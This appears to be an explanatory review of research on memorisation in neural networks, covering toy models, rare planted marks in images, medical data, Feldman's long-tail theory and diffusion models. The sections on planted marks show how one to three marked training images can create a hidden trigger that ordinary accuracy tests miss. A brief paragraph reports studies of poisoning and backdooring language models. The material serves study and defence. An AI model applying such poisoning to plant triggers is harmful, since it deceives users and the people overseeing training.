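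The middle regime arose largely because training failed to find the solution with the lowest loss. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), a collection of preliminary results, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan report retraining the network with many learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step. They found that storing points gives the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 training points, and that general features fit the training data better beyond that.

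Between roughly 10,000 and 500,000 training points, the original networks learned general features even though a solution that stored points would have fit the training data better. Each feature appears about ten times in 10,000 points and about 500 times in 500,000. This training procedure therefore begins to find general features at about ten appearances, before they become the best way to fit the data. At these dataset sizes, a more thorough search for the lowest training loss would have led to more memorisation.

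The stored solution also changes as the training set grows. Two random training points have about a 1% chance of sharing a feature, so in small sets overlaps are rare and each point can have its own corner. Above about 1,000 points, there are too many overlaps for exact storage, and the network begins to store clusters of points that share features. Datapoint features and general features are therefore better seen as the ends of a range, with the directions that represent these clusters in between.

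### Does the account hold for other networks?

Henighan and colleagues propose that memorisation happens when a network operates on datapoint features. They call this theory "naive" and expect it to be too simple. They also chose the task to make the effect as extreme as possible. Elhage and colleagues had been similarly cautious about superposition in general, writing that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

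A similar switch occurs in a different model, the Hopfield network, which is an associative memory that settles into a complete stored pattern when given a damaged version of it. Negri and colleagues (2023), in *Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model*, studied such networks with patterns built from a common set of features. With enough related patterns, the network began to settle into the features themselves, although it had never been given them separately. *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples* (2024) adds that, with still more patterns, the network can also settle into combinations of those features that it never stored. In this model, the network switches to features after the number of patterns has exceeded its storage capacity. That is closer to the explanation that Jermyn's test counted against,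 so the two models may switch for different reasons.

Schaeffer and colleagues dispute that datapoint features necessarily generalise badly. In linear regression with more weights than examples, the standard solution is a weighted sum of the training examples. It predicts by comparing a new input with each example, and its predictions are often good. The hand-built pentagon fails because its stored points have nothing in common and the threshold suppresses partial matches. Comparing new inputs with stored ones can work well when the examples have much in common.

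In an ordinary network, nobody has a list of the true features, but the training examples are known. Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, used this to look for memorised examples in a network with 512 hidden neurons that classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. For each training image, he searched for the direction v that singled it out most strongly:

D*ᵢ = maximum over v of (v · hᵢ)² / Σⱼ (v · hⱼ)²

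Most images had similar scores, but a few scored almost 100 times higher than typical, and these tended to be oddly written digits. Olah was tempted to conclude that the network had memorised them but considered the evidence far from conclusive.

Hobbhahn's follow-up makes that conclusion doubtful. He obtained a similar curve of scores, but it hardly changed during training. Even an untrained network, which has not memorised anything, ranked the images in much the same order. Weight decay had almost no effect on the scores, and misclassified images were spread about evenly over the range. The most likely explanation is that a high score mostly shows that an image is unusual. Unusual images may well be the ones a network memorises, but testing this requires training networks with and without them.

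The original dimensionality measures have also been a poor guide to generalisation. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) trained networks with four hidden layers on a rule with 30 inputs, each +1 or −1, of which only eight affected the answer. Some networks learned from the true answers and others from the same answers in shuffled order, which no rule could predict. The dimensionality of the training examples did not differ between the two groups, although it should if memorising networks give more space to individual examples.

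The dimensionality of features gave a mixed result. With 20,000 training examples and true answers, the first layer had the expected pattern of a few prominent features and the rest near zero. In the final layer, the networks trained on shuffled answers had this pattern instead, while those trained on true answers had a diffuse spread. Judging by the final layer would therefore have favoured the wrong networks, since the test loss was 6.4 with shuffled answers and 0.0000002 with true ones. Changing the scale of the networks' outputs also shifted the scores considerably.

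Elhage and colleagues introduced a measure of the dimensionality of features, and Henighan and colleagues extended it to training examples, in both cases for networks that reconstruct their own input. There is no standard way to apply either measure to other networks, so Göring and colleagues had to adapt them. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against dimensionality as a general test than against the idea that networks store individual examples along separate directions.

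Larger models provide some support for that idea. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) examined a language model with 7 billion weights and an image classifier trained with 10% random labels. They measured curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Each memorised example depends on its own directions, so these look nearly flat in an average over many examples, even though earlier work had linked memorised examples to sharp curvature. Directions that many examples use keep a moderate curvature in the average. The researchers could therefore separate the two kinds of direction without knowing which examples the models had memorised.

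The researchers used the usual test for verbatim memorisation, with an opening of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and a continuation of 48. In one layer of the language model, memorised texts activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than other texts, while other texts activated the most curved tenth 26% more strongly. When the researchers removed the flat directions from the weights, the model recited much less. It also became worse at arithmetic and recalling facts, but logical reasoning and answering questions from a supplied text held up.

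These results fit a division between example-specific and shared directions, but only as a matter of degree, because differences of about 25% mean that both kinds of text use both kinds of direction. Merullo and colleagues also did not find the single direction per memorised passage that the polygon would suggest.

Other work on language models suggests that no such direction exists for long passages. According to *Guess or Recall* (2025), which summarises experiments by Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), certain sequences in the opening of a memorised text act as triggers. Each trigger supplies some influential words of the continuation, and the model fills in the rest using its general language abilities. Memory for a paragraph is therefore spread over many triggers and depends on abilities that the model also uses for new text. *Reason to Rote* found that the components for memorised and correct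 answers overlap, which also suggests that language models use general abilities to reproduce what they have memorised, unlike the toy network, which needs no general features to store a point.

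## A mark that appears on one training image

It is hard to tell what a network has stored about an ordinary training image, because nobody knows which detail to look for. Two groups avoided this problem by adding a detail themselves. Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks*, put a small letter on a single training image. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added patterns to anywhere from one to several thousand images. In both studies, networks linked the mark to the label of the few images that carried it, and reacted to the mark on other images.

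Hartley and Tsaftaris give a hypothetical example of the danger. Hospitals remove patients' names from X-rays before using them as training data, but the removal can fail. If one X-ray showing pneumonia still has the patient's name on it, a classifier trained on it might be more likely to predict pneumonia for another patient whose X-ray shows the same name.

### Measuring the effect of one letter

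The planted mark was a five-by-five-pixel letter A near the top left corner of the image. The researchers trained a separate network for each image they marked, using handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) or photographs (CIFAR10). They kept the weights from the point when the loss on held-out images was lowest, so the networks were not overfitted in the usual sense.

Their score suits an outside auditor who knows what the mark looks like but has neither the training data nor the marked image's label. The auditor takes pictures from an unrelated collection, such as photographs for a network that reads digits, and makes two altered copies of each. One copy has the letter in the corner and the other has a patch of random pixels. The auditor then measures how far each alteration moves the network's output, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

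D = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

P(y) is the probability that the network gives class y for the unaltered picture, Q(y) is the probability for the altered one, and the sum runs over all classes. D is zero if the alteration changes nothing. The score is

M = average D for the letter − average D for random patches

For example, a network with two classes might give each a probability of 50% for some picture. If the letter changes the probabilities to 70% and 30%, D is 0.087. If a random patch instead changes them to 55% and 45%, D is 0.005. This picture then contributes 0.087 − 0.005 = 0.082 to M. A score above zero counts as memorisation.

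The score subtracts the effect of random patches because anything stuck on a picture may disturb a network. But a letter might disturb a network more than random pixels do, even if the network never saw the letter in training. An earlier version of the study, *Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks* (2022), tested for this using images of digits. None of the 15 networks trained without the letter scored above zero, compared with eight of the 15 trained with it.

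Hartley and Tsaftaris count any learning of the letter as memorisation, because only the marked image could have taught the network to associate the letter with a class. This is a broad use of the word, since the network might well have classified that image correctly without the letter.

The table gives the highest score for each combination of network and dataset, and the average over the marked images that scored above zero. Convolutional networks apply the same small detectors across the whole image, while fully connected ones have a separate weight for every pixel.

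| Network | Images | Highest score | Average of scores above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 0.0038 | 0.0013 |
| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST | 0.030 | 0.0093 |
| Small convolutional | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.012 |
| Small convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | 0.085 | 0.028 |
| Medium convolutional | CIFAR10 | 0.058 | 0.018 |
| DenseNet, 100 layers | CIFAR10 | 0.72 | 0.38 |

Of the two CIFAR10 networks, DenseNet was more accurate on held-out images (about 92% against 72%) and reacted more strongly to the letter. But the researchers tested DenseNet on only four marked images.

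These scores do not measure how much the letter favours the marked image's class. To measure this, the researchers used the label and added the letter to training images of the same class, for 100 marked digits and 100 marked photographs. Even for the five most affected in each group, the letter raised the average probability of the class by only four to six percentage points more than a random patch did. For some marked images, the letter lowered that probability.

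The outcome also depended on chance. When Hartley and Tsaftaris trained five networks on the same marked image, changing only the random numbers used in training, the score was often positive in some runs and negative in others. Measurement error was too small to explain the differences. So even if one network shows no sign of memorising the mark, another trained on the same data might still memorise it.

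The researchers had expected the letter to matter most on images that were hard to learn. They found a weak correlation between difficulty and the letter's effect for digits, and none for the other datasets. They also put the letter on the digit that had the least influence on the network's prediction for itself. Its influence was low because the network could learn it from similar digits. Adding the letter raised its influence to the level of the most influential digit.

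In one network, a neuron in the last hidden layer responded to the letter but not to random patches, so the network seems to have represented the letter separately from the digit beside it. In the toy network that stored whole training points, one feature had almost no effect on its own. A likely reason is that everything else about a marked digit also occurs on thousands of other digits, so the letter is the only new thing to learn, but in the toy network's small training sets, all ten features of a stored point could be new at once.

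### Measures against overfitting

Three common measures against overfitting did not prevent the effect. On CIFAR10, the average score was 0.018 without them, 0.13 with data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies), 0.38 with dropout and 1.7 with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. On MNIST, the score rose from 0.0013 to between 0.0033 and 0.039, except that augmentation and dropout together left it unchanged. On Fashion-MNIST, the differences were not statistically significant.

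Hartley and Tsaftaris conclude that these measures make memorisation more likely, but the averages do not establish this because they include only images that scored above zero. An average can therefore rise while the number of affected images falls. It is safer to conclude that the effect persisted under all three measures.

Their explanation for why augmentation did not help is plausible. The network sees a slightly different version of the marked image in every epoch, and the researchers chose crops that never removed the letter. This is like training on many marked images with the same label. Stopping training early did not help either, because the networks began to react to the letter early in training.

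### One to three images can be enough

Yang and colleagues studied how the effect grows with the number of marked images. They used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which have 60,000 training images each, and CIFAR10, which has slightly fewer. They chose a class, such as the digit 0, and added a pattern to 0, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20, 100 or more of its training images. Three of the patterns were small shapes in a corner, three were random noise of different strengths over the whole image, and one resembled the digit 1.

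They then compared the network's output for each test image with and without the pattern. Their spurious score is the share of test images x for which

f(x with pattern) − f(x) > 1/10

where f is the probability that the network gives to the chosen class. All three datasets have ten classes, so the threshold of 1/10 is one divided by the number of classes. A score of 0.3 would mean that the pattern raised the probability of the chosen class by more than ten percentage points on 30% of the test images.

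With the strongest noise pattern, the score rose significantly as the number of marked images went from zero to three, for both classes tested in each of the three datasets. In some cases a single marked image was enough. The pattern resembling a 1 also had an effect when added to images of 0, so a mark can work even where it overlaps the object.

Networks generally learned the spread-out patterns more easily than the small ones, but the spread-out patterns also changed the images more. On CIFAR10, the strongest noise moved an image more than five times as far from the original as the largest of the small patterns did, measured across all pixels. The correlation between the size of this change and the average score was at least 0.84 on every dataset. The comparison therefore can't show whether spreading out a pattern matters apart from its total strength.

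The type of network mattered for small patterns. With fewer than 100 marked images, only fully connected networks learned the clearest one. A small convolutional network needed slightly more, and the deep convolutional networks ResNet and VGG hardly learned it. The high scores that Hartley and Tsaftaris found for DenseNet don't necessarily contradict this, because M reflects any extra movement in the output, while the spurious score counts only increases of more than ten points. In a follow-up study, *Neural networks memorise personal information from one sample*, Hartley, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) trained 100 ResNets on CIFAR10 with one marked photograph. They counted 46 as having memorised the letter, with an average increase of about three percentage points. Yang and colleagues' threshold would miss most increases of that size.

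Planted patterns are artificial, so Yang and colleagues also tried natural backgrounds. They used NICO++, a collection of 55,838 photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as autumn, grass and dim light. They removed every training image with a given context and then put a few back, all showing the same kind of object. If the only autumn scenes show aeroplanes, a network might call a bear in an autumn wood an aeroplane. In five of nine such trials, ten images were enough to make the network mistake significantly more of the other objects in that context for the chosen kind. Ten images are about 0.02% of the collection, and the network had been pretrained on ImageNet.

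*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that whether planted documents affected a language model depended on their number, not their share of the training data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), however, 250 such documents had no effect after later training stages.

### Why a standard test misses the fault

The patterns were almost undetectable from ordinary test accuracy. Across all the networks in Yang and colleagues' main experiments, including those trained with thousands of marked images, accuracy stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% on MNIST and between 87.6% and 89.3% on CIFAR10. It varied more on Fashion-MNIST, from 85.9% to 90.3%, averaging 89.0%.

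The researchers then simulated a distribution shift by adding the pattern to every test image from the other classes. Strong patterns partly obscure the image, so they lowered accuracy even for networks trained without them. Accuracy fell further once the training data contained about 10 to 100 marked images (roughly 0.02% to 0.2% of the total). So one to three marked images can noticeably change a network's probabilities, but it usually takes more to change many of its predictions.

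A standard test misses this because the mark is as rare in the test set as in the training set. If a share p of the test images carry the mark, then

accuracy = (1 − p) × accuracy without the mark + p × accuracy with the mark

Suppose a network gets 98% of unmarked images right but only 50% of marked ones. If one image in 60,000 has the mark, the extra errors on marked images lower overall accuracy by less than 0.001 percentage points. A test set of 10,000 images has an 85% chance of containing no marked image. If a new scanner puts the mark on half of all images, accuracy drops to 74%.

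The network also uses the mark to classify new images, where it can indicate the wrong label. The network can then do worse than if it had never seen the marked image, because it misclassifies images it would otherwise get right. A feature that doesn't transfer at all, such as a fact that a model can recite only in its original wording, just doesn't help the model on new inputs.

Common shortcuts are easier to find than rare ones because a test set contains plenty of examples with and without them. For instance, *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a classifier that recognised collapsed lungs much better on X-rays that showed a chest drain, which is a treatment for the condition. For a rare mark, someone has to suspect it and add it to test images. Looking through the training data can also help. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision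 Models* (2025), a red square appeared on training images of sheep but on no test images, so methods that examine only the test image could not find it. Tracing a wrong answer back to the most influential training images revealed the square, although the square was not rare in that experiment.

### Why so few examples suffice, and what helps

Yang and colleagues analysed a simple linear model in which each input consists of a real feature and a place where the mark may appear. For a rare mark, the equations for the best-fitting model reduce approximately to

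shift = r · qs / (qs + v + λ)

The shift is how far the mark moves the output towards the chosen class. Here q is the share of training examples with the mark, s is the mark's squared strength, v is how much inputs vary in that place anyway, and λ is the strength of weight decay. The shortfall r is how far the model's average output for the class falls below its target when the model uses only the real feature.

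If the marked place is blank in every other training image and there is no weight decay, v and λ are zero and the shift equals r, however small q is. Even one marked example then produces the full shift, because nothing else in the training data limits the weight on the mark. With one marked example in 60,000 and s = 1, the shift is half of r if v + λ is also 1/60,000, and less than 2% of r if v + λ is 0.001.

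The formula comes from linear regression, but Hartley and colleagues found something similar in neural networks in a follow-up study. They trained 500 networks to separate two groups of points using two coordinates. A third coordinate was zero for every point except one, and 82.6% of the networks memorised that exception. When the other points had random values in the third coordinate, the figure fell to 41.4%. By the same logic, a network should be more likely to memorise a name on a single X-ray if no other image has writing in that place.

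It also suggests two remedies. Weight decay increases λ, and adding random noise to the training images increases v. At a suitable strength, both lowered the spurious score in Yang and colleagues' networks and improved accuracy on marked images, with little loss on ordinary ones. Neither removed the effect completely, and too much noise obscures the real features. Gradient clipping, which limits how far a single training step can move the weights, did not help without also lowering accuracy on ordinary images.

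Deleting the marked images after training did not work either. The researchers trained finished networks for another 70 epochs without those images, and separately tried a method that estimates what the weights would have been without them. The spurious scores stayed about the same. This makes sense for continued training, because none of the remaining images contains the mark, so training on them gives the network no reason to change what it has learned about it.

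### Tests on medical data

In the follow-up study, Hartley and colleagues also tested the hypothetical X-ray case. They wrote the invented name "JOHN" on one image from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, and covered the same place on all the others with a black rectangle. They counted six of ten networks as having memorised the name. In the examples they show, heatmaps of the image areas that influenced a prediction centred on the name, and on the patient's body after they removed the name.

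However, the average effect was small, about 0.7 percentage points. Part of it may be an artefact, because this study compared marked images with unmarked ones instead of with random patches, so some networks might have reacted to any lettering. The black rectangles also made the name the only thing that varied in that corner, and a rare mark should have the most effect under that condition. The experiment makes the danger to other patients with the same name credible, but does not show that the name would often change a diagnosis.

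A patient's own body can also serve as the mark, so a much larger study did not need to plant one. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, tested whether a model's predictions for a patient differ if that patient's earlier records were in its training data. They used four large collections of heart recordings, chest X-rays and health records. For each model type, they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so any given patient's earlier records were used to train about half the models. They then compared the two groups' predictions on that patient's later records, which were not used to train any model.

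Most differences were small, but some exceeded 70 percentage points. When the researchers split the models at random instead, they found no significant differences. The effect became rarer as more time passed since the patient's last training record, but in one collection it still appeared in some records made more than 25 years later.

The models' predictions shifted towards the patient's earlier state of health. When patients returned with a new condition, models trained on their earlier records were more likely to miss it. When patients' health had not changed, these models were more accurate. Since most returning patients have no new condition, an ordinary trial on them could make the memorisation look like an improvement. The number of missed diagnoses was modest, and Knolle and colleagues selected test data with more new conditions than usual, so the study is better evidence that memorisation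 can cause missed diagnoses than of how often it does.

They also tested differential privacy, a training method that adds noise and limits how much any one part of the data can affect the model. Applying it to single records reduced the effect without removing it, because the influence of several records from the same patient can still add up. When they applied it to whole patients, at most two later records were affected at any setting they tried, but diagnostic accuracy fell. Part of that loss came from their simple method, which kept only one record per patient.

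## Rare images whose memorisation improves accuracy

Memorisation can help a network on new inputs, although it can also mislead it, as when the network links a stray letter or a patient's old records to a label. If a training set contains only one photograph of a bobsled seen from above, a network that memorises its label may recognise a similar photograph that it would otherwise get wrong. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that for many kinds of data the most accurate learner has to memorise such rare examples, and that it can't do this without also memorising outliers and wrong labels.

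### The long-tail argument

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subgroups. Pictures of birds, for example, show many species, photographed close up, in foliage or in the sky. A few subgroups are common and many are rare, but the rare ones together make up a large share of the data. Statisticians call this a long-tailed distribution. The learning algorithm has no advance information about how common each subgroup is, and it often can't classify a subgroup's images reliably until it has trained on at least one of them.

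A training set of n images will then contain many subgroups with exactly one image each. Memorising that image helps with later images from the same subgroup if the subgroup makes up about 1/n of all data, but it is useless if the image is an outlier that will almost never recur. A learning algorithm cannot distinguish these cases from a single image.

One of Feldman's examples has 10,000 training images and two kinds of rare subgroup. Half of all data comes from 5,000 subgroups that each account for one image in 10,000, and the other half comes from 50 million subgroups that each account for one image in 100 million. The training set will contain exactly one image from about 1,840 subgroups of the first kind and about 5,000 of the second. A learner that memorises all 6,840 of these images can classify the 1,840 subgroups of the first kind, which make up 18.4% of future images. Memorising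 the other 5,000 images brings almost no benefit but doesn't lower accuracy. If there are two equally likely labels, a learner that ignores all 6,840 images gets half of that 18.4% wrong, so it loses 9.2 percentage points of accuracy.

In general, each single image that the learner gets wrong costs it, on average,

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where α is the frequency of a subgroup and E is the average over all the frequencies a subgroup might have. The ratio is the expected frequency of a subgroup that has appeared exactly once. In the example it is about 0.27/n, because 27% of the single images come from the more common kind of subgroup.

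Feldman also calculated the increase in error for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 training images, about 17% of the images are the only ones from their subgroup, and τ is about 0.47/n. If there are ten classes, guessing gets 90% of these images wrong. The increase is therefore about 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or seven percentage points, on top of the 15% error of the best possible learner. This result depends on many subgroups having a frequency near 1/n. If every subgroup is either much more common or much rarer than that, ignoring single images barely increases the error.

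The same reasoning applies when some labels are wrong. If the label on the only image of its kind is more likely to be right than any other label, the best policy is to memorise it, even though some labels memorised this way will be wrong. But when a mislabelled image resembles many correctly labelled ones, the learner can infer the right label from them, and memorising the wrong one can do harm.

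### Scores for memorisation and influence

Feldman defined the memorisation score of a training example as

mem = P(network gets the example right, trained with it) − P(network gets it right, trained without it)

The probabilities reflect the random choices made in training. The score is near 1 if networks get the example right only when it is in the training data, and near 0 if they would get it right anyway. The influence score makes the same comparison for a different example:

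infl = P(network gets a test example right, trained with the training example) − P(network gets the test example right, trained without it)

Measuring these scores directly means leaving out one example, retraining many times, and repeating this for every example. For 50,000 images, that takes millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a method that needs fewer training runs. They trained each network on a random 70% of the data, so each image was included for some networks and left out for others. They could then use the same networks to score every image.

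Suppose 2,000 networks are trained, about 1,400 with a given image in their training data and 600 without it. If 98% of the 1,400 classify the image correctly but 15% of the 600 do, the image's memorisation score is 0.98 − 0.15 = 0.83. If 80% of the same 1,400 networks and 50% of the 600 classify a certain test image correctly, the training image's influence on that test image is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. With this many networks, chance typically shifts these estimates by about 0.02.

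The method that needs less computation measures something slightly different from the original score. Suppose two training images are so alike that a network can classify both if it trained on either one, but neither otherwise. Leaving out one image makes no difference if the other is still there, so the original score is 0 for both. But a random 70% of the data lacks the second image 30% of the time. Including the first image matters only in those cases, so its score is about 0.3.

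### What the networks memorised

Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, 4,000 on MNIST and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes with 500 training images each. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Images with scores near 0 looked typical of their class, while those with scores near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled.

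Removing that 32% from the training set lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of randomly chosen images. The difference is modest, but the memorised group included mislabelled images, whose removal should improve accuracy. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) found that removing the most memorised examples also lowered accuracy more than removing random ones in three language tasks.

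To see whether individual memorised images mattered, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class. They required the training image to have a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| Dataset | Pairs | Different test images | Share of test set | Test images linked to only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
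| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Of the 1,462 ImageNet test images, 1,298 depended strongly on a single training image. This matters for the theory because a learner can't tell a subgroup's only representative apart from an outlier.

The researchers then retrained networks on CIFAR-100 without the training images in these pairs. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 linked test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. The memorised images had therefore helped almost only with the test images that resembled them.

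Most memorised images had no such partner. About 410,000 ImageNet training images scored 0.3 or more, while the pairs contain at most 1,641. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in machine learning, also notes that not every memorised example significantly affects a test example. Many of these images may be useless outliers, but the test set is also small. A subgroup that makes up one in 1.28 million images has only about a 4% chance of appearing among 50,000 test images, so the experiment would miss most of the images worth memorising.

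Feldman and Zhang also tested whether memorisation happens in the final layer. They took a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only its final layer on random 70% subsets of the training images. Only 38 images had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The earlier layers, which had been trained on every image, already placed the unusual images close to others of their class.

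In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues found that memorisation of an example often depends on only about five neurons or channels. They devised a training method that directs memorisation to chosen neurons. Switching these neurons off reduced accuracy on the memorised examples from 100% to 3% and narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. Feldman proved that this gap is essentially equal to the average memorisation score, so it shrinks whenever a network memorises less. A smaller gap is therefore not in itself evidence of better performance on new images.

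### Transfer by resemblance

Memorising one image helps a network classify another only if its predictions for the two are linked. Feldman's theory assumes such a link, called coupling, between images of the same subgroup. Coupling is easiest to see in a method that gives each new image the label of the most similar training image. If the images of a subgroup are all closer to one another than to any other image, one labelled example is enough for the whole subgroup. Feldman proved that some linear classifiers also have this property when the subgroups are distinct enough, and expected neural networks to have it too. With coupling of strength λ, between 0 and 1, getting a single training image wrong raises the expected error by λτ instead of τ.

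A distribution shift can change both factors. Suppose the only training photograph of a bobsled from above shows it in sunshine. Test photographs from the same source probably show sunshine too, and the network classifies them correctly because they look like the one it memorised. Overhead photographs from a night race belong to the same subgroup but look quite different, so λ may be close to zero. The network could memorise the training photograph without learning a property that is still present at night, such as the shape of the runners. The subgroup's frequency can also change, and if it never occurs in use, memorising it brings no benefit.

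Feldman and Zhang's test images came from the same sources as the training images, so a high influence score does not guarantee that the benefit will persist in new conditions. The highest scores are the least reassuring because pairs of training and test images with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. More than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of these came from different series, but they still looked very similar. A network that has memorised a wrong label may also give that label to similar images.

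The resemblance can be limited to one part of the input. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, trained networks to add the values of three symbols, each in its own picture. Nearly all the symbols were handwritten digits, but ten were unfamiliar characters with values from 0 to 9, each of which appeared exactly once in training. The test examples contained two of the unfamiliar characters together, which no training example did.

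Three of the networks processed each picture separately and then combined the results. Without weight decay, their test loss was between 0.14 and 0.18. Strong weight decay kept them from fully memorising the rare examples, which raised their training loss only slightly, to between 0.02 and 0.05, but raised their test loss to between 0.64 and 2.87. A fourth network, which mixed the three pictures from its first layer on, had a test loss of about 23 both with and without strong weight decay. Memorising the rare characters therefore helped only the networks whose design let them reuse what they had stored in new combinations.

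A network can learn the value of a new character from one appearance by subtraction. If three characters total 12 and the network has already learned that two of them are worth 3 and 4, the new one must be worth 5. If two new characters appear in the same training example, the example determines only their sum. Zhou and colleagues proved that, in a linear model without noise, this subtraction recovers most of the rare features in the training data, including many that appear once. It works because most examples contain at most one rare feature.

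The test used the same drawings of the unfamiliar characters as training did, so the result is evidence that networks can recognise a memorised symbol in a new combination, but not that they would recognise it in different handwriting.

### Suppressing memorisation while keeping the data

Removing an image from the training set also removes anything it contributes to patterns shared with other images, so a fall in accuracy measures the value of the image as a whole, not just the value of memorising it. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, published in July 2026, Becker, Konrad and colleagues kept all the images and made them harder to memorise. They gave the network an extra output that predicts random labels assigned to the images, and added a penalty that grows when those predictions are correct. The penalty pushes the layers below that output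 to discard details that identify single images.

With the full ImageNet training set, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, even a weak penalty lowered test accuracy. On subsets of ImageNet, the penalty helped only when the subset was large. It helped considerably when the researchers added wrong labels to ImageNet, as one would expect, because memorising those labels has no benefit. On ImageNet-LT, a version in which some classes have very few training images, networks trained with the penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images.

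Becker and colleagues suggest that the amount of data explains these differences. Whatever many images of a class share is probably a real property of the class, but a few images may share something by accident, just as some irrelevant coin-flip properties still fit the first few examples. A network that can't use the details of individual images then has to rely on these accidental similarities, while one that memorises can at least recognise new images that resemble a training image.

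Two further results complicate this explanation. CIFAR-100 has near-duplicates in its training and test sets, so memorisation raises test accuracy, and the penalty lowered accuracy less when the researchers used a version with those test images replaced. On ImageNet, applying the penalty to the last layer also shifted memorisation to earlier layers. Test accuracy no longer improved when they applied it to every layer, so the original gain may have depended on which layers memorised images as much as on the total amount of memorisation.

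The loss of the smallest classes fits a prediction of Feldman's theory, that any limit on memorisation reduces accuracy most for rare groups. Differential privacy is one such limit, and Feldman cites a comparison in which it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Feldman also cites work that found larger losses for less well represented groups. Compressing a model can have a similar effect.

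### Objections to the theory

Arpit and colleagues concluded that memorisation is not necessary for learning, because measures such as dropout can limit the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data. Feldman replied that nearly all of their networks still fitted the true training labels almost perfectly but got at most 78% of test images right, so they must have memorised many of the labels. Two measures kept training accuracy down to around 97%, and under these, networks that were less able to fit random labels also did worse on test images.

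A rival account, benign overfitting, holds that memorisation is harmless rather than useful. As the essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* explains it, a network learns the general pattern and also stores the exceptions, each of which distorts predictions only for inputs very close to it. Feldman replies that in the problems where researchers have proved that overfitting is benign, methods that leave some examples unfitted do just as well. Benign overfitting therefore doesn't explain why the most accurate image classifiers fit nearly all their training examples. The two accounts are compatible, since a network may memorise some images that help and many more that make no difference.

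Becker and colleagues question Feldman's memorisation score. Across CIFAR-100 images, they found a correlation of only 0.08 between the score and how often their extra output predicted an image's random label. They argue that the score measures generalisation rather than memorisation, because it depends on whether a network can work out an image's label from the rest of the data. Two similar images can therefore both get low scores even if the network has memorised both.

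The two measures can differ because a network may keep enough detail to identify a typical image, which gives a high random-label accuracy, without needing that detail to classify it. Feldman's theory is about images that the network needs to memorise, so the low correlation between the measures doesn't refute it. But it means that penalising random-label accuracy tests the theory only indirectly.

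The proofs also make the strong assumptions that every image in a subgroup has the same label, that the subgroups don't overlap, and that the learner can't predict the label of an unseen subgroup well. Whether the last assumption holds depends on the learner as well as the data. A network with broader pretraining might recognise a bobsled from above without having seen one from that angle, so it wouldn't need to memorise the photograph. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), another survey, says it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets, and that memorising can lower accuracy when many labels are wrong.

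### Diffusion models copy typical examples first

In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) found that diffusion models, which generate images or text by starting from noise and removing it step by step, memorise typical examples before unusual ones. They counted a training example as memorised if the model generated a copy of it. Feldman's theory might suggest that unusual examples are always memorised first, because once a model has learned the general patterns, most of the remaining loss comes from examples that don't fit them, so further training should fit those next.

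The researchers trained models on 20,000 different strings of symbols, built from rules that combine small parts into larger ones. Some rules were much more common than others. There were about 6.4 billion possible strings, so a model was unlikely to produce a given training string by chance. At intervals during training, they generated 100,000 strings and noted which training strings had appeared for the first time. On average, strings made of common parts appeared earlier than strings made of rare ones.

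The same order appeared with photographs of celebrities' faces, which are labelled for 40 attributes such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick". A model trained on 10,000 of these faces tended to copy those with common combinations of attributes first. Before it copied many whole faces, it went through a stage of producing common features too often, as the models trained on strings did. Training sets with more rare features took longer to memorise.

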